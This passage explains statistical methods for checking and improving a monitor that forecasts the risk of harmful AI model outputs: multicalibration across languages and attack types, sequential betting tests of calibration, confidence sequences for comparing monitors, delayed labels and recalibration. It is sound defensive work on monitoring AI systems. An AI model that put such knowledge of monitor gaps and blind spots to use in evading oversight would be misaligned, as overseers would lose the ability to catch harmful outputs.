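for every forecast value $v$ and every group $g$. In practice one allows small gaps and ignores very small groups. An algorithm can move an existing monitor towards this standard. It looks for a group and a range of forecasts with a large gap, shifts those forecasts by the gap, and repeats the search. If a share $s$ of all outputs has a gap of $d$, the shift lowers the Brier score by $sd^2$. The score can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. In the example, the two shifts lower it by 0.0064, which shows that correcting groups can also make forecasts sharper.

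The monitor has to be able to recognize the groups when it makes the forecast. If an analyst identifies an attack type only weeks later, any calibration gap for that type is important to know about, but the monitor can't correct it until it can detect the type.

Because harmful outputs are rare, an operator can check calibration for only a limited number of groups. Five languages, ten topics, ten attack types and five forecast ranges make 2,500 combinations. Even 100,000 labelled outputs contain only about 3,600 harmful ones, an average of fewer than two per combination. Multicalibration is less demanding if each language, topic and attack type is its own group. There are then 25 groups and five forecast ranges, or 125 combinations. Each output belongs to three groups, so these combinations average about 86 harmful outputs each, though many will have far fewer.

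In Gao's AgentDojo results, the text monitor's overall false-alarm rate at the 5% limit was 2.7%, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. Two false alarms are too few to establish a difference between programs, though they do show that a low overall rate doesn't guarantee a low rate for each group.

### Tests that allow constant checking

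An operator will want to check calibration every week. Even if the monitor is perfectly calibrated, a standard test at the 5% level, run on each week's new outputs, would raise at least one false alarm in 93% of years. Testing only at the end of the year avoids this but leaves a faulty monitor running for months.

A betting scheme solves the problem. A sceptic starts with \$1 and believes that an output with forecast $f$ really has a risk of $q$. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, multiply the sceptic's money after each outcome by

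$$\frac{q}{f}\ \text{ if the output is harmful,}\qquad \frac{1-q}{1-f}\ \text{ if it is harmless.}$$

If the forecast is right, the average multiplier is $f\cdot\frac qf+(1-f)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-f}=1$, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the same result that limits false alarms in e-valuator, the sceptic then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching \$20. The operator can check the sceptic's total after every label and reject calibration as soon as it reaches \$20. The sceptic may choose a new $q$ for each output, as long as the choice uses only the forecast and earlier data. Henzi and colleagues estimate $q$ from earlier outcomes by isotonic regression.

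The new test also removes the need to choose bins. On predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, the traditional test gave p-values from 0 to 0.91 for a single method, depending on the bins. However, the new test detected miscalibration less often than the traditional one in simulations.

An operator can also use the formula to work out how much data they need. This table shows how many labelled outputs it typically takes for the sceptic's money to reach \$20, if the sceptic knows the true risk.

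| True risk ÷ forecast | Harmful outputs needed | Outputs, forecast of 3.6% | Outputs, forecast of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 15 | 205 | 7,700 |
| 1.5 | about 40 | 740 | 27,700 |
| 1.25 | about 125 | 2,800 | 103,000 |

Estimating the risk of harm takes more labels when harm is rarer. The number of harmful outputs needed in the sample depends almost entirely on how much error is acceptable, so if harm is half as common, about twice as many outputs must be labelled. For a language that makes up 2% of traffic, a random sample of all traffic would have to be 50 times as large as a sample of that language alone, so it is better to sample the language separately.

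#### Errors that change direction

In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) developed tests in which a sceptic bets that forecasts of a quantity are miscalibrated, and applied them to 22 German weather stations. For wind forecasts at Schwerin, the sceptic had more than ten million times the starting money at the end of 2011, but almost nothing at the end of the full period of about five years. The forecasts had been wrong in one direction until the end of 2011 and in the other direction afterwards, and the sceptic lost by continuing to bet on the earlier direction. Because the errors cancelled, the forecasts looked calibrated over the whole period.

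A monitor could show the same pattern if it overstated risks before a model update and understated them afterwards. Rejecting calibration when the sceptic's money first crosses \$20 is valid whatever happens later. A fall in the money doesn't prove that the monitor has improved, because its error may only have changed.

#### Comparing two monitors in use

An operator considering a replacement can run both monitors on the same outputs and compare their Brier scores. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) provides a *confidence sequence* for the average difference in scores. This is a series of intervals, one after each outcome, with a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average difference up to that point. The operator can therefore stop the comparison at any time, whereas the intervals of Lai and colleagues are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.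 The method also doesn't assume that traffic or monitors stay the same.

Their simplest version has a half-width after $t$ outputs of

$$\frac1t\sqrt{(t+\rho)\ln\frac{t+\rho}{0.05^2\rho}},$$

where $\rho$ is a constant that determines at which sample size the interval is narrowest. After 10,000 outputs and with $\rho=1{,}000$, this is 0.030. That is useless for rare harm, because the Brier scores of monitors A and B differ by only 0.017. Choe and Ramdas recommend a second version that adapts to how much the score differences vary. For A and B, its half-width after 10,000 outputs would be about 0.005, which is enough to show that B is better.

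They also compared baseball forecasts by the website FiveThirtyEight with betting odds over 25,165 games. The intervals showed a clear advantage for the odds only after about 10,000 games. The method compares averages since the start, so a monitor that was better for a year can remain ahead for some time after it has become worse.

### Late and revised labels

Labels often arrive at different speeds. If a judge clears harmless outputs within a day but sends suspected harm to people who take a week, the latest outputs will seem almost free of harm. If users report harm quickly and nobody labels the rest until later, the latest outputs will seem more harmful than they are. An operator can avoid both errors by grouping outputs by the day the model wrote them and scoring a group only once all its labels have arrived.

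Delay also affects the betting test, because several outputs may come from the same new attack before the first of their labels arrives. Their outcomes can then depend on each other even if the monitor used all the information it had. When outcomes arrive $h$ steps late, Arnold and colleagues split the forecasts into $h$ separate series, each containing every $h$-th forecast, and average the winnings. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) explains that the threshold also has to rise by a factor of $e\ln h$ when the delay is more than one step. For daily forecasts with outcomes seven days late, the sceptic would need about \$106 instead of \$20.

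Labels can also change after they arrive, when a company rewrites its policy or replaces its judge. In the audit by Mishra and colleagues, switching from the first person's labels to the second's would have cut the number of answers labeled harmful by 36%. An operator who keeps the original forecasts can score them again under the new labels. Having each new judge label the same fixed set of outputs also shows how much of an apparent change in risk comes from the judge.

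### When to recalibrate

Frequent recalibration adds noise. An estimate of the base rate from 36 harmful outputs has a typical error of about 17%. Refitting the monitor every week on that many would shift its forecasts by a similar proportion even if nothing had changed. It is therefore better to recalibrate for a reason, such as a successful bet against the forecasts or a known change to the writing model, its sampling settings or the judge.

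Recalibration should use recent outputs, including stopped ones that the operator has finished generating offline, and apply the sampling weights. If only the average forecast is wrong, correcting just the constant $b$ in Platt scaling needs the least data. If a proper score shows that the monitor has lost skill, the monitor needs retraining, not just recalibration.

Running the old version silently beside the new one for a while then lets the operator compare the two on fresh traffic.
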